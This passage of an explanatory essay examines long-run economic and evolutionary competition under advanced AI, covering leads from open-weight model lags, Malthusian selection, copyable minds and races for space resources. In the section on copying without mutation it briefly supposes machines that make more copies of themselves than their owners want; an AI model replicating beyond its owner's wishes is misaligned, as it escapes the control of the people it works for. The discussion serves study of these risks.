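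A bloc that succeeded might also turn on itself. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, of whom 51 trade only with one another until the other 49 are irrelevant. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the winners together, or a government might stop its own citizens from splitting off. Potential members also have reason to hesitate because a 51% group has to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99%, and the excluded 49 would have a long time to recruit two defectors.

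A single company could keep its secrets better than a country full of competing companies. But to outgrow the world, it would need both a monopoly on advanced AI and more than half of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson at first thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year after AI reached human level. He later added that it seemed more plausible if a software explosion came first.

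### What rivals can copy and what they can't

The spread of AI itself gives some evidence of how long a lead lasts. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind.

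Other measures give longer lags. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and it found a lag of four months for January to May 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on tests of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The longer figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test, even without meaning to. Companies may also have better unreleased models, which would make the real lead longer still.

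These lags are short by the standards of most industries, but their importance depends on how fast economies grow. If economies doubled every year, a lead of 93 days would make one actor 19% larger than an otherwise identical rival. If they doubled every week, which Forethought's researchers discuss as a possibility, it would make that actor about 10,000 times larger. In the model of accelerating growth, the lag stayed at five periods while the ratio of the actors' sizes grew enormously. A steady lag of a few months therefore does not guarantee that leads in size will stay small.

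Actors who adopt a capability later pay less for it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. An actor who waits three months to adopt a new capability may therefore pay about a third of what the first adopters paid.

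Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and a commenter on their article suspected that investors' subsidies account for part of the fall in cost. Estimates also vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

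A discount on last season's AI helps Anna less when she is bidding against someone with this season's than when she has a fixed job for it to do. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance, which makes open models less of a threat to them than they appear. But staying at the front costs more every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

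A country that copies a model also needs computers to run it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. One of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. If the advantage comes from running millions of AI workers, a country that gets the same model three months later but has a seventh of the chips is still far behind.

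Chips leak to rivals too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. Ideas leak more easily, because people change jobs and talk. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects this to stop once AI does the research, since no human would know the important secrets and the owner could prevent the AIs from leaking them. If so, even a small country with a head start of months or years could outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked or embargoed it. Intent alignment strengthens this argument, because an AI that tries to do what its owner wants won't defect to a rival. But a rival's AI spies would be just as loyal to the rival, and buyers could still reverse-engineer any robot that the leader sold.

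Shortages of physical resources may also slow the leader. Research experiments need computing capacity, so an AI workforce that doubles every month may end up waiting for the same chips. Factories need minerals, power and land. The guest on Forethought's podcast argues that raw materials aren't a hard barrier, but even a temporary shortage gives followers time to catch up. A shortage can instead help the leader if it has already bought the supply.

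Rivals who expect to fall behind might also use force. In the model, the smaller country is strongest relative to the larger one on the first day, so if it is going to threaten an attack, it has reason to do so early. It needn't match the leader's output. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because of its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul. The more technology favours defence, the bigger and faster a lead has to be before one country can overwhelm the rest. Davidson deliberately leaves all this out, so his estimate of what a leader could do is too high for a world in which others can see the lead coming.

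### When a delay is permanent

Growth can't accelerate forever, and how much Clara loses by pausing depends on what happens when it stops. Suppose she and Bruno both start at 2 again, and technology can't take either of them beyond 100. Bruno reaches 100 after 4.9 periods. Clara, who paused for one period, has only 9 at that point, so he is briefly eleven times as large as she is. She catches up one period later, when she also reaches 100.

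But suppose actors divide up unclaimed resources, such as seabed minerals or the solar energy that misses the Earth, in proportion to their size. With the same length of pause, Clara gets 8% of them if this happens at period 4.9 and half if it happens at period 5.9.

A reflective actor who delays thus falls behind only temporarily if the technology remains available to her, growth levels off for everyone at about the same point, and nobody permanently takes what she needs before she catches up. Her disadvantage becomes permanent if a rival uses a temporary lead to claim things in fixed supply or to prevent her from growing. If both keep growing exponentially at the same rate, she also never catches up, but the ratio between them stays constant.

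Davidson makes the corresponding argument about countries. A country that reached 90% of world output through better technology would lose its lead once it hit the limits of technology and the others caught up. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it would keep its advantage. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so resources owned here would matter little by comparison. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space, which depends on whether the first to arrive can exclude others.

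Clara probably won't know in advance when the claiming will start. A joint pause with Bruno would protect her, but only if nobody outside the agreement kept growing.

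## Malthusian models and the selection of preferences

So far Anna, Bruno and Clara have each remained one person while their fortunes grew. If the number of people can grow too, total wealth can rise without the average person becoming richer. Thomas Malthus, an English economist writing around 1800, argued that population tends to grow until most people have only just enough to live on. Economists and biologists have since used his argument to predict which preferences survive.

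### How numbers drive income down

Suppose each person in a valley needs 100 sacks of grain a year to live and raise enough children to replace themselves. While people get more than 100 sacks each, the population grows. Because the amount of land is fixed, every extra worker adds less grain than the one before, so grain per head falls until it reaches 100 sacks and growth stops. A better plough makes people richer for a while, but the population then grows until each person is back to 100 sacks.

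Now suppose some families spend a tenth of their grain on musicians. They need about 111 sacks a head to maintain their numbers, while other families need only 100. At 111 sacks, the other families keep growing until everyone is down to 100. The musical families then have only 90 sacks a head left for food and children, so they dwindle until none remain, even though nobody has attacked them. Robson (2001) notes that Charles Darwin reasoned from Malthus in this way, inferring that if population tends to outgrow output, there must be a struggle for existence and therefore natural selection.

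The musical families would survive if they owned the land and collected rent from everyone else, because their income would then be above average. Selection might also stop before it had eliminated them. *Struggle for Existence* (2018) analyses models in which every group's growth slows together as the total population approaches a limit. For example, if two groups start with one member each, initially grow at 4% and 2% a year, and share a limit of 100, the faster group ends up with about 90 members and the slower one with about 10. At the limit each group only just replaces itself, so the mix stops changing. But if the faster group kept filling more than its share of the places left by deaths, it would eventually replace the slower one entirely.

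### Which preferences survive

Hansson and Stuart (1990) formalized the argument in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*. In their model, population adjusts to the available resources, and in the long run everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants. The population is then as large as the environment can sustain. The survivors behave as if they cared about the consumption of each person in every later generation as much as their own. They follow the golden rule of saving, which gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption.

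Saving at the golden-rule rate is far less extreme than saving everything, as a power maximiser would. People in the model have to consume to have children, so a family that saved too much would accumulate wealth but have few heirs. An AI-managed fund doesn't need to consume, so selection among funds can favour more saving than selection among families.

*Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013) reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate that selection would produce a discount rate between zero and a few per cent a year. It adds that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, so either selection is still under way or the model leaves out something important. *Consumption and fitness* (Collins 2011) identifies two assumptions that could fail. One is that more consumption means more descendants, which is plainly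 untrue of most people in rich countries today. The other is that savers can keep their savings and pass them on. Where theft is common, families may do better by eating their harvest than by storing it.

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, added sexual reproduction. A child has only half of a parent's genes, so a gene for making sacrifices spreads only if the child gains at least twice what the parent gives up. Over a generation, this implies a discount rate of about 2% a year. A principal who leaves her fortune to an exact copy of herself, or to an AI that keeps her instructions unchanged, avoids this dilution. Selection among such principals should therefore favour more patience than it did among our ancestors.

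### How farmers replaced foragers

Assadi's main historical example, the spread of farming, fits the Malthusian pattern well. Settled life shortens the gap between births (*The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, 2016), so farmers could multiply even if each was less healthy than a forager.

Farming spread across Europe mostly because farmers had children and moved, taking the place of foragers, and less because foragers copied their neighbours. In the estimates reviewed by *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025), copying accounts for between zero and about 40% of the speed of farming's advance.

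The evidence that early farmers were worse nourished is good but less uniform. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents, although in some regions people stayed the same height or grew taller. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (2016) and found stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) attributes the declines to famine, a narrower range of nutrients, and the infections that came with settled life.

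But height is an imperfect measure of nourishment. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) found that European foragers had genes for greater height than the farmers who followed them. Some of the difference in height between their skeletons therefore reflects ancestry rather than hunger. Ancestry doesn't explain the increase in bone disease that archaeologists found alongside the loss of height.

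We can't tell from bones or DNA what anyone intended. Individual families presumably did choose to plant crops, and they may have been right to, given that their neighbours were multiplying. Assadi holds that nobody chose the overall result, since no one in the Stone Age could have coordinated such a choice for all of humanity. That makes the view very plausible, though less certain than the displacement itself.

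### Groups that still have many children

For the past two centuries, output has grown faster than population, and most people in rich countries have spent the gains on things other than children. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stopped changing, he argues, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control, and cultural change might produce these preferences sooner than genetic change.

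High-fertility religious groups are the closest thing to a present-day test of these models. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect whose women had nine children on average, according to research from the 1980s and earlier. The sect kept growing even though many members left. With nine children per couple, a group grows as long as more than two in nine stay, and it more than doubles each generation if half stay.

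The Amish are a more current example. About 400,000 live in North America, their population has been doubling roughly every 20 years, and more than four in five of their children stay in the church. If this continued, they would outnumber today's US population in about two centuries.

Parents can pass on high fertility through upbringing or genes. Bostrom cites studies that found some genetic influence on how many children people have. One of them, from 2001, also found that Catholic women had about 20% more reproductive success than women of other religions, and that university-educated women had 35% less than women with under seven years of schooling. But in rich countries, people from large families have only slightly more children than average, so parents outside closed communities pass on the trait only weakly.

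The main reply is based on the *demographic transition*, the fall in birth rates that has followed rising incomes, better schooling and lower child mortality in almost every country. It has affected devout societies too, and Hutterite women now have far fewer than nine children. Perhaps no group can stay both rich and fertile for long. But if a group does resist the transition, its share of the population will grow faster because birth rates elsewhere are low. Assadi adds that rapid technological change keeps altering which practices are advantageous, so selection has little time to favour any of them. If technology eventually stops advancing, selection will have that time, so two centuries of low fertility are weak evidence about the next two thousand years.

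Even if the Amish population keeps growing, its share of wealth may grow more slowly than its share of people, because ten heirs who split a farm equally each get a tenth of it. But extra children are also extra principals, and where each adult has one vote, a growing group gains political influence long before it owns much.

### Minds that could copy themselves

Bostrom's two scenarios begin with *uploads*, hypothetical computer emulations of particular human brains. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy wouldn't need to grow up, so Bostrom thinks the population could double within days. No economy could keep up for long, because even if people expanded through space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of time, while the population grew exponentially.

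In the first scenario, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions about how to live. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy ends up full of complicated systems that may not be conscious. This assumes that dividing up a mind makes it more productive and that human-like minds have no special advantage. Bostrom acknowledges that modules might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, or might be too hard to standardise, but he sees no strong reason to expect either.

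In the second scenario the workers remain conscious but never stop working. The scenario assumes that humour, play, friendship and art no longer help anyone to compete. One objection is that such activities advertise health, wit or wealth, as a peacock's tail advertises fitness. Bostrom replies that minds which reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, and that an auditor could verify their abilities using fewer resources. He adds that many costly signals aren't worth preserving, such as the Kwakiutl people's potlatch ceremonies, in which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of property.

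The economist Robin Hanson describes such a world in more detail in *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015). He argues that the supply of uploads, which he calls *ems*, could grow as fast as factories made computers. This would speed up economic growth, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit what extra machines could produce, and would push wages down to subsistence.

Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage would be the cost of hardware and power, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to persuade two productive ems to compete for the job. A $1 million training course shared by a million copies adds only $1 to the cost of each. An em that refuses low pay has little bargaining power if a rival will work for less and make as many copies of itself as employers want.

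Biological humans fare very differently in Hanson's account. In his book *The Age of Em*, they earn no wages but live comfortably on the margins of em society. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), describes their prospects as immense prosperity. They live on investments, which Hanson says in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* they have to acquire before their wages disappear.

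In both of Bostrom's scenarios, an upload has to work to support itself, but Clara doesn't. She can have an AI do her arithmetic and still enjoy doing sums, and her AI can work while she sleeps. Living costs of $100,000 a year would lower the annual growth rate of a $10 million fortune by one percentage point, but that of a $10 billion fortune by only a thousandth of a point. Selection against leisure is therefore weak among rich owners and severe among minds that live on what they earn.

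### Who gets the rent

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines alike. Both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. In a simple version, output is

$$Y = T^{\alpha}\,(A_hL_h + A_mL_m)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $T$ is a fixed factor such as land, $L_h$ and $L_m$ are the numbers of humans and machines, $A_h$ and $A_m$ are their productivities, and $\alpha$ is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land.

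For example, let $T$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be one half. Suppose a human and a machine each need one unit of output to survive, but the machine does ten times as much work. The populations below could be in millions.

| | Humans | Machines | Output | What a human's labour earns | Total income per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Humans own the land and multiply | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
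| Humans own the land and don't multiply | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Machines own the land | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | – |

Machines reduce what human labour earns to a tenth of subsistence, but if humans own the land, the economy can support almost three times as many humans. If they limit their numbers, each has 2.6 times what they need to subsist. If machines own the land, a human could earn only a twentieth of subsistence, and the human population disappears. The machines then produce only for one another, contrary to the common belief that an economy always needs human customers.

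Korinek finds that, as machines keep improving, human numbers and wages fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: humans keep all the rent from scarce resources, human consumption requires nothing scarce that machines also want, or machines need something that only human labour can supply. Legal freedom for machines would not by itself displace anybody, because machines that owned nothing but their labour would be what Korinek calls "emancipated but broke", earning only their subsistence.

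### When the pressure reaches owners

If Clara copies her intent-aligned AI a million times, she gets a million workers but no new principals. The copies have no children to feed and no claim on what they produce. Competition pushes the price of their labour down to the cost of chips and electricity, which benefits Clara as long as she owns other things. An owner whose only income comes from hiring out AI workers would lose, since anyone could undercut her. Someone who starts with neither property nor useful labour is destitute from the start, however obedient her AI is.

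The pressure can spread to owners if principals copy themselves. Suppose Bruno uploads, makes 999 copies, and divides his fortune equally among all 1,000. Together they are no richer than he was, and Clara has lost nothing. But suppose a public fund pays an equal dividend to each of 100 people, and Bruno makes 900 copies that count as people. His share of the dividends rises from 1% to 90%, and everyone else's falls by nine tenths. Shares of the vote would change in the same way. Bostrom warns that guaranteeing uploads an income while allowing unlimited copying would bankrupt any welfare system. So if principals can copy themselves, society would have to restrict either copying or what each copy can claim.

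AIs could also become owners. An aligned AI wouldn't steal Clara's land, but someone could give it land. Bruno might leave his fortune to a trust that has no beneficiary to spend the proceeds, and instruct an AI to make it grow forever. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) describes how AIs that already have some resources could lawfully accumulate more, for example through greater patience and productivity. Korinek also sees a forerunner in large technology companies, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. Some of the competitors could be human. Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* includes people who buy superior abilities among those who might outbid everyone else for scarce resources.

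Finally, rivals can make it more expensive for an owner to stay alive. Suppose Anna has a fixed income of $50,000 a year and spends $30,000 on food, energy and housing. If expanding data centres and factories raise these prices by 3% a year, she can't afford them after about 17 years, even if nobody takes her property. She would be safe from these price rises if she owned enough farmland and solar panels to supply herself, because the value of what she owned would rise too. She would still have to turn down increasingly generous offers for the farm and resist anyone who tried to take it by force or taxation.

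In each of these cases, the number of principals, or the resources other principals command, grows while the supply of something Anna needs stays fixed. Otherwise, Malthusian pressure affects only the workforce. Anna may still lose share to principals who save faster, which Bostrom distinguishes from running out of resources. He considers even a shrinking share a disaster because more resources would go to worse uses, but Anna could still build clinics.

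### Copying without mutation

Evolution needs variation, and in biology much of it comes from copying errors. Digital copying can make these errors extremely rare. If a storage system flips one bit in a thousand, storing every bit three times and taking the majority value reduces the error rate to about three in a million. Storing five copies reduces it to about one in a hundred million. Bostrom also suggests checking that each upload is identical to the original before running it.

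Errors too small to notice could still spread. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and copies of themselves. An ordinary machine makes one replacement for itself and spends the rest of its effort on goods for people. A faulty one makes 1.01 copies, which inherit the fault. If buyers can't tell the two apart, faulty machines that began as one in a million will be as numerous as ordinary ones after about 1,400 rounds of production.

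If buyers understand every machine perfectly, the price of faulty machines drops, firms stop supplying them with electricity, and the faulty machines die out. But Ely and Szentes show that this protection fails if buyers' measure of what a machine does is even slightly noisy. As the fault gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage in copying. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines, and people consume nothing.

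This result holds only if nobody can recognise a faulty program. A buyer can check that a program matches an approved original bit for bit without understanding it, so exact copying with verification would stop faults from spreading. The danger is more realistic when machines design or train their successors, because a new model has no original to match. A machine that makes more copies than its owner wants is also no longer intent-aligned, so this cannot happen if all AI is intent-aligned. That assumption then has to hold after every round of retraining.

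Selection can shift the mix of values without mutation, because people's values already differ. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects billions or even trillions of ems to descend from each of about 1,000 originals. Even if every copy were perfect, the population would come to resemble whichever originals were best at their jobs and most willing to be copied. The same applies to principals. Bostrom is confident that some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to gain an advantage. But without new variants, selection can only increase the share of values that someone already holds, and it stops when the most competitive of them have taken over.

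New variants can also arise without copying errors, because minds learn, grow, acquire new abilities and talk to one another. According to Bostrom, the only sure way to prevent this would be to ban experimentation altogether. If a few people each year come to prefer expansion to hobbies, at least as many must change in the opposite direction to keep the number of expansionists from growing.

People might also change themselves on purpose because they see that they are falling behind. Anna could ask her AI to help her care less about clinics. Bostrom suggests a safeguard: a person could let trusted agents, perhaps including an earlier copy of herself, reverse any change she would not have approved beforehand. This would protect Anna's values from accidental drift. But if she had changed to compete, reversing the change would also bring back the disadvantage that made her want it.

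## The race for unclaimed resources in space

Anna could protect herself from rising prices by owning a farm and some solar panels, but almost all of the universe is still unowned. Unless someone settles ownership in advance, its resources will go to whoever reaches them first and can hold on to them. Clara could keep up with a power maximiser on Earth by saving as much as it did. In space she might still lose, because her rival may be willing to burn the resources they are racing for to go slightly faster.

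### Hanson's frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race for unclaimed resources in space. Colonists travel as *seeds*, which could range from a speck of machinery to a large ship. The first colonists to land a seed at a site, such as a star, keep that site. The seed builds up an industry there and launches more seeds at sites further out.

The average number of seeds from one colony that survive the flight is

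$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C\,A(x)}.$$

Here $R(s)$ is the amount of resources the colony has available after growing for $s$ years, $C$ is the amount needed for one seed, and $A(x)$ is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive a flight of distance $x$. Hanson calls $G$ generational growth.

Suppose seeds travel at half the speed of light, and dust and breakdowns destroy half of the remaining seeds in every light-year of flight. The table shows how fast a line of colonies advances if each colony sends its seeds so far that only one survives.

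| Years of growth before launch | Seeds the colony can afford | Distance of flight (light-years) | Years from one landing to the next | Speed of advance ÷ speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 14% |
| 20 | 64 | 6 | 32 | 19% |
| 30 | 1,024 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| 40 | 2,048 | 11 | 62 | 18% |

A colony's line advances fastest when each colony grows for 30 years and aims ten light-years away. A colony that grew for as long but aimed only six light-years away would have 16 surviving successors instead of one. However, its line would advance at only 14% of the speed of light, and its descendants would keep arriving at sites that others already held.

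That is why the leading edge settles at $G = 1$. If colonies there had more than one surviving successor each, some could launch a little earlier or aim a little further and pull ahead without dying out. Their descendants would form the new leading edge, and this would continue until nobody could go faster without dying out.

The same pressure makes colonists devote many resources to sturdier seeds. If a better design halved the rate of loss, one seed in 32 would survive ten light-years instead of one in 1,024, so a colony would use up to 32 times as many resources on each seed.

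Colonists who fall behind through bad luck still want to catch up, so they strip their sites and leave as quickly as they can. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling, meaning whatever supports rapid growth, and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The trunks might include most starlight and most of the mass of stars, if collecting them takes too long to help in the race. Slower settlers could later use what remained. Hanson admits he hasn't modelled these later waves properly, but one that moved at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume.

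The model assumes that settlers' values differ, or change, enough for some settlers to put speed above everything else, and that colonies are free to act on those values. It also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in sites that no one has reached. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Finally, the model assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the race lasts enough generations to eliminate slower strategies.

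Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a later version for general readers, adds that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. Hanson gave the full set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

The later version is also less bleak about what happens behind the frontier. A colony could stay competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of its resources to people who gave up the race and developed the site. Selection works only weakly against this. Those who stayed could spread to the empty sites around them and hold them, because Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed site takes more resources than it yields. The values that prevailed in a region long after the frontier had passed would then depend mainly on which colonists had left people behind and what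 those people wanted.

### Racing first and using the resources later

Clara could plan for this from the start. A 2012 reply to Hanson describes two neighbouring civilisations, where one wants to fill the universe with flourishing lives and the other wants only to expand. The first can send out probes that behave almost exactly like the second's during the race, then turn to creating flourishing lives once the race is over.

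Its probes need to carry an extra instruction to do so. By the reply's guess, this would take up perhaps a billionth of a probe's memory. Since memory is a small part of a probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the expansionists would gain a hundredth of a light-year and arrive about four days earlier. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

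Larger slowdowns would be much more serious. Suppose Clara and a power maximiser start ten light-years apart at the same moment and send probes in every direction at nearly the speed of light. If her probes are slower by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, they arrive first only within a sphere with a radius of about $10/(2\varepsilon)$ light-years.

| Clara's slowdown | Her delay over 10 billion light-years | Radius of the region she reaches first (light-years) |
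|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 4 days | 5 trillion |
| One part in a billion | 10 years | 5 billion |
| One part in a million | 10,000 years | 5 million |
| 1% | 100 million years | 500 |

Because the universe is expanding, nothing that leaves here now can ever reach places more than about 15 billion light-years away. With a slowdown of one part in a trillion, Clara's region extends far beyond that distance, so the two of them split everything within reach almost evenly. With a slowdown of one part in a billion, she gets less than 4% of it, and with a slowdown of 1%, she gets a small patch of one galaxy. The reply therefore depends on cosmic expansion limiting the race and on the slowdown being extremely small. In an endless universe, she would eventually lose nearly everything even with a slowdown of one part in a trillion.

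Actors also have less reason to burn resources for speed as the universe fills up, because fewer sites remain for a faster probe to claim. Clara would have no reason to burn the last resources.

Hanson, commenting on the reply, agreed that patient competitors could do this, but said that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as aggressively as everyone else for billions of years and then stop. He was told that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. If all AI is intent-aligned, the probes have this self-control by assumption, provided that every copy stays aligned.

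Clara wouldn't even have to know what she wanted before launching. She could tell her probes to claim sites, hold them, and wait for further orders.

### How much speed extra resources can buy

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out how fast a group with mature technology could send its probes. Suppose it turns a fraction $f$ of its mass $R$ into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. Setting the available energy equal to the probes' kinetic energy gives

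$$(1-f)Rc^2 = (\gamma - 1)fRc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{f}, \qquad v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}.$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $v$ is the probes' speed, and $\gamma$ is a moving probe's total energy divided by its energy at rest.

| Share of mass made into probes | Speed ÷ speed of light |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.995% |

Each further gain in speed takes more resources and looks smaller. But over 10 billion light-years, again ignoring cosmic expansion, a probe at 99.995% of the speed of light arrives 50 million years before one at 99.5%. If the first to arrive keeps everything, that gain of half a percentage point determines who gets the resources.

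A richer group can therefore beat a poorer one to every destination by sending the same probes to the same places and using its extra mass to launch them faster. Suppose one group has 60 units of mass, another has 40, and each makes 20 units into probes. Their probes fly at 94% and 87% of the speed of light, so at a distance of a million light-years the richer group arrives 94,000 years earlier. With 60% of the combined mass at launch, it gets all of the sites that both groups are aiming for.

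The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets. This plan depends on secrecy, because if the richer group found out, it could do the same and still win. The poorer group could also exploit a mistake by the richer one. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches directly to a target 200 light-years away and takes 240 years to get there. Its rival would need 361 years to go directly, but instead it gathers resources from nearby stars and then travels faster, arriving after 214 years in total. To win this way, it has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

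None of this depends on what either group wants. A power maximiser benefits only if it is already richer when the race begins, perhaps by saving more or growing faster. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* therefore argues that actors will mostly settle the contest on Earth or within the solar system, and treats an interstellar race as a failure that would waste resources. In one of its examples, an actor spends $500 million on solar collectors around the Sun, which power the mining of asteroids to make more collectors. A rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A commenter doubted that anyone could do this in secret, since most of the technology doesn't exist and developing it would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme.

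### When it pays to wait

An early launch is not always an advantage. If waiting $d$ years would raise the speed of a probe from $v_1$ to $v_2$, the later probe still arrives first at a distance $L$ whenever

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d.$$

On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a probe that is one part in a billion faster makes up for a year's delay in launching. So while probes are still improving, Clara can spend years thinking about what she values and lose nothing, because her later probes will overtake the earlier ones. Hanson similarly argues that while growth at home was fast, richer and more advanced expeditions could overrun colonisers who left early.

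This protection disappears once technology stops improving. A year's delay then puts Clara a year behind at every destination. The protection also helps the rich more than the poor. A weaker group that expects to lose a race between mature probes has a reason to launch early and quietly, even if its probes will probably fail.

### Burning galaxies for small gains

The reply to Hanson assumes that Clara will burn as many resources as her rival for as long as the race lasts. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith worries about a rival that burns more than she could accept. He imagines a power maximiser that reaches a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to reach the next one 1% faster. Even someone who only wanted to turn galaxies into paper clips would think this was crazy.

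Suppose Clara could burn a galaxy she already held to get ahead of her rival. She would do so if it won her ten others, but not if it won her only half of one. She could also match her rival's burning at every step, so that neither gained ground. Copying her rival would preserve her share of the territory, but it would use up much of what she wanted the territory for and could leave her with little of value.

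Two actors like Clara could agree to stop. Clara and a power maximiser that wanted to hold as many galaxies as possible might also agree, because both would regret the waste. The rival in Carlsmith's example is harder to deal with because it wants to consume resources for the sake of consuming them, so it would refuse. He says that the seriousness of the problem depends on the physics, and that he isn't an expert on it.

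One reply he has heard is that everyone will soon reach the top speed, after which burning more resources achieves nothing. This reply works only if extra resources can't raise the top speed any further. Otherwise, even if everyone's probes travel close to the speed of light, a rival with slightly faster ones would still arrive first.

Sandberg finds several possible limits on a probe's speed. Probes have to brake when they arrive, and braking from 87% of the speed of light requires a probe 3.7 times as heavy as its payload even with a perfect rocket, or about 64,000 times as heavy with a fusion rocket. At high speeds, gas between the stars also acts like a beam of radiation. It would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at 99.7% of the speed of light, and a thin rod a metre long at 99.995%. If everybody has the same technology, everybody can use the rod, so they all face the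 same limit.

Dust does less to equalise competitors' speeds, because a heavier probe survives larger impacts. Doubling a probe's mass shrinks the gap between the top speed that dust allows and the speed of light to about a quarter of its previous size. Extra resources would therefore continue to increase probes' speed until some other limit applied.

Even so, Sandberg doesn't expect much waste. A single solar system has enough resources to send probes towards all the galaxies within reach at 87% of the speed of light. At the most extreme speed he considers, where collisions with the faint radiation that fills space begin to create new particles, the launch would take about 100 million times as much, which is still a tiny fraction of the resources of the roughly $10^{22}$ stars within reach.

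He names two exceptions. Flights might be so dangerous that a group had to send enormous numbers of probes for one to survive. Or rivals whose probes had all reached the top speed might keep launching more in the hope that one would arrive first, which could use up any amount of resources. A ceiling on speed would therefore stop Clara's rival from outrunning her, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the burning of resources.

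### Whether the first to arrive can stay

The other reply is that galaxies are easy to defend. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, considers a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge isn't a physicist and warns that the analysis may contain mistakes.

An attacker's best weapon at first would be a laser powered by all the stars in a galaxy. It could blow the Earth apart in a fraction of a second, and its victims would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But the attacker's information about where its targets were would be five million years old by the time the beam arrived. The laser could hit stars and planets, which follow predictable paths, but would almost always miss habitats that moved at random.

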